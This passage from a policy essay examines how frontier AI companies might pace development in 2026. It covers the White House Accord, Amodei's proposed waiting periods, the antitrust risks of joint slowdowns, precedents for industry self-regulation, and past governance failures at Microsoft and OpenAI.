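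Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who reportedly opposed the government-backed version of that body, signed the White House Accord, which sets out a different principle: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). This implies that a company can act safely without knowing what its rivals are doing. That is true of fixing a faulty sandbox, which costs little and protects the company itself, but much less true of halting a training run whose dangers fall mostly on other people. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in leaving the decision to each company, because it sells chips to the ones that would slow down.

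Amodei (2026) put more weight on law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He proposed risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model could help improve the next one. Under these proposals, an authority could also stop the training or use of very capable models that failed safety standards, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

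The 90-day wait slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose each model has to help build its successor. If building one takes six months, the wait reduces the number of generations from two a year to about 1.3. If AI has cut the work to one month, the wait reduces the number from 12 a year to three. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

| Proposal | What companies would do | What would hold rivals to it |
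|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Admit evaluators; agree on standards and limits to the pace | Regulation, with a voluntary agreement in the meantime |
| Altman, September | Slow down enough for safety cases and monitoring | Each company's own commitment, until a federal framework exists |
| White House Accord, signed by Huang | Run their own controls and audits | Reputation |
| Amodei, November | Assess risks, pass tests and wait before using a new model to build the next | Law, and an authority that can block a model |
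| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Never build "superintelligent" AI | A permanent legal ban |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar thinks slowing down is too weak a response to AI that people may be unable to control. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states could build such systems first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan covers aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who could switch it off. President Trump had already called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The state newspaper *China Daily* compared the September plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

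Competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. In August, PYMNTS had drawn a similar contrast between OpenAI and Meta in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The companies that called for restraint also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before it put further frontier releases on hold, and the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that OpenAI kept releasing too. Releases are a poor measure of the pace of training, since a company may have finished a model months before releasing it. But rivals can see releases, and a company that sees four new models in five weeks is unlikely to conclude that its competitors have slowed down.

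### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to produce less can charge more, and customers have no other seller to turn to. An agreement to improve products more slowly has a similar effect, because no company needs to fear that a rival will offer something better.

Courts judge such agreements in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", and courts don't examine their effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that which rule applies would probably decide the case, and that a good safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as a bare restriction. The law firm says an agreement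 to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow development together.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors may not excuse an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could reply that they are restricting a dangerous activity rather than price competition, but they would have to persuade a court.

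On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew they needed permission, and that they went ahead without it. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They object that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, but they don't claim that the safety worries are fake.

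The plaintiffs would struggle to prove an agreement, because four executives can publicly favour slowing down without agreeing to do it, and none of the September posts set a date or a limit. Subscribers would also find it hard to show that they got worse products than they otherwise would have, since several of the companies had recently launched new models. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, though, because a company's lawyers will consider it before the next joint meeting.

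Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the three companies working on a standards body needed no waiver to talk about safety. Both may be right, because they seem to mean different kinds of conversations. Current and former officials told the companies much the same thing, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. A 2014 statement by the department and the Federal Trade Commission already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

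Nicholas Felstead, a legal scholar, argued before the dispute that uncertainty alone can stop useful cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he writes that fear of investigation may deter joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources, even when they are clearly beneficial. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he considers the harder case of a coordinated, verified pause and warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

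The request for a waiver met strong resistance. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. It is also unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow one, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

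A government promise not to sue would help only partly, because customers could still sue. Full protection would need an act of Congress. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, registered joint research projects are already judged by the more lenient rule of reason and face limited damages, but Holland & Knight considers this protection partial.

The White House Accord probably does little to reduce the companies' antitrust risk. They can cite it when they meet to write standards, and a court may view meetings that the president encouraged more favorably. But presidential approval doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The accord also doesn't mention a common pace, so it wouldn't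 help the companies defend an agreement to set one.

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to give each other the assurance that an assurance game requires. Embedded evaluators partly solve this problem, because each company can admit them on its own and they can publicly confirm that it has halted training. A law requiring every company to meet the same standard would be safer, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

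### The case for self-regulation

Developers know their own systems better than any agency does, and can change their rules in days. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. Self-regulation may also be the only option, because the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation and prefers what the president calls "tremendous self-policing" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

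Amodei gives a further reason, which he calls the "race to the top". When a new employee joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages. If he is right, acting safely alone is worth more than 0, because it attracts good staff. But this works best for practices that let the company stay at the frontier, since a researcher who admires a company for halting may still want to work where the newest models are.

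Critics fear that the leading companies will write rules that suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, and for that reason doesn't want the industry to police itself. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a familiar way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company adopts a burden it can bear and then asks the state to impose it on everyone. The article borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, one for profit and one on principle, and argues that in this case the same person plays both roles.

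Anthropic's side answered that it tries to slow down the leaders and help smaller competitors. A post archived by The Code points out that the California safety laws it discusses exempt companies below a certain size, and that Anthropic's preferred kind of pacing would not restrict companies that are catching up. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for a company that has nearly caught up, which would become subject to the full set of rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

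Others think the rules are too weak to do much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already do most of what the 308-word accord calls for, so if Congress later turns its terms into law, newcomers will bear most of the cost. Such a law could protect the signatories from competition without restraining them much.

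Older industries offer evidence about when self-regulation works. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no penalties or outside inspection.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies found an effective way to police one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows the chief executives how each one compares. In 1988, the institute's president wrote a scathing letter to the directors of Philadelphia Electric, whose control-room staff had slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant, and the company's top managers soon left. The institute had the backing of a federal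 regulator, which had already shut the plant down. Every nuclear company also knew that one more serious accident could close the whole industry. AI companies may share that fear, but they have no such regulator. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares AI with aviation and medicines, where a single company that ignores the rules can endanger the public even if all the others follow them.

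### The Deployment Safety Board

Years before the accord, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review the most capable new models for serious risks before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft ran a public test in India that the board had not reviewed. The test involved a version of the Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable unreleased model.

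This became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the *New York Times*. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board found out after reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

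OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review informally. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that management did not mention it during a six-hour board meeting, and that an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway afterward and told them about it.

The voting rule made no difference, because the question never reached a vote. Microsoft had the model on its own computers and a search engine to put it in, so it could go ahead without OpenAI's help. It also faced no publicly known penalty. The body would have been harder to bypass if Microsoft had needed something from it, such as a digital key that unlocked the model only after approval. A consortium of rivals would find such a control harder to set up, since each company trains its own models and holds its own weights. It would have to rely on evaluators inside each company to report a missed review, and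 on a contract with heavy penalties for the breach.

This was a small test, and it caused no serious harm. But it happened between two close partners that shared a contract and billions of dollars. Competitors with less to lose from a quarrel would probably ignore each other more easily.

### The dismissal that lasted five days

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had clear legal authority over the company. Its members were Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

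Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers. By Monday, it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many stood to lose money, because a planned sale of staff shares depended on the company's survival. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat.

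OpenAI's board backed down, though nobody had legally overruled it, because the people it needed could move to a company that already had the chips and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If they had gone, the directors would have controlled a company without staff while the researchers continued the same work elsewhere. The board also gave employees no detailed reasons, so they had little to weigh against their loyalty and their shares.

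A law firm's review for the new board later found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and worries about product safety had not caused the decision. The episode is therefore much better evidence that a board's power depends on people who could leave than of how staff would react to a halt over a real danger. A halt would threaten their jobs less than the collapse of the company would, and some OpenAI researchers signed the July 2026 petition for a slower pace.

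A board that may have to impose an unpopular halt can publish the conditions for one in advance, so that staff have accepted them before their shares are at stake, and have its reasons ready to give on the first day. It can also ask major investors and chip suppliers to agree by contract not to take over a run that the board has stopped. OpenAI's halts in 2026 did not test any of this, because there is no sign that its management opposed them.
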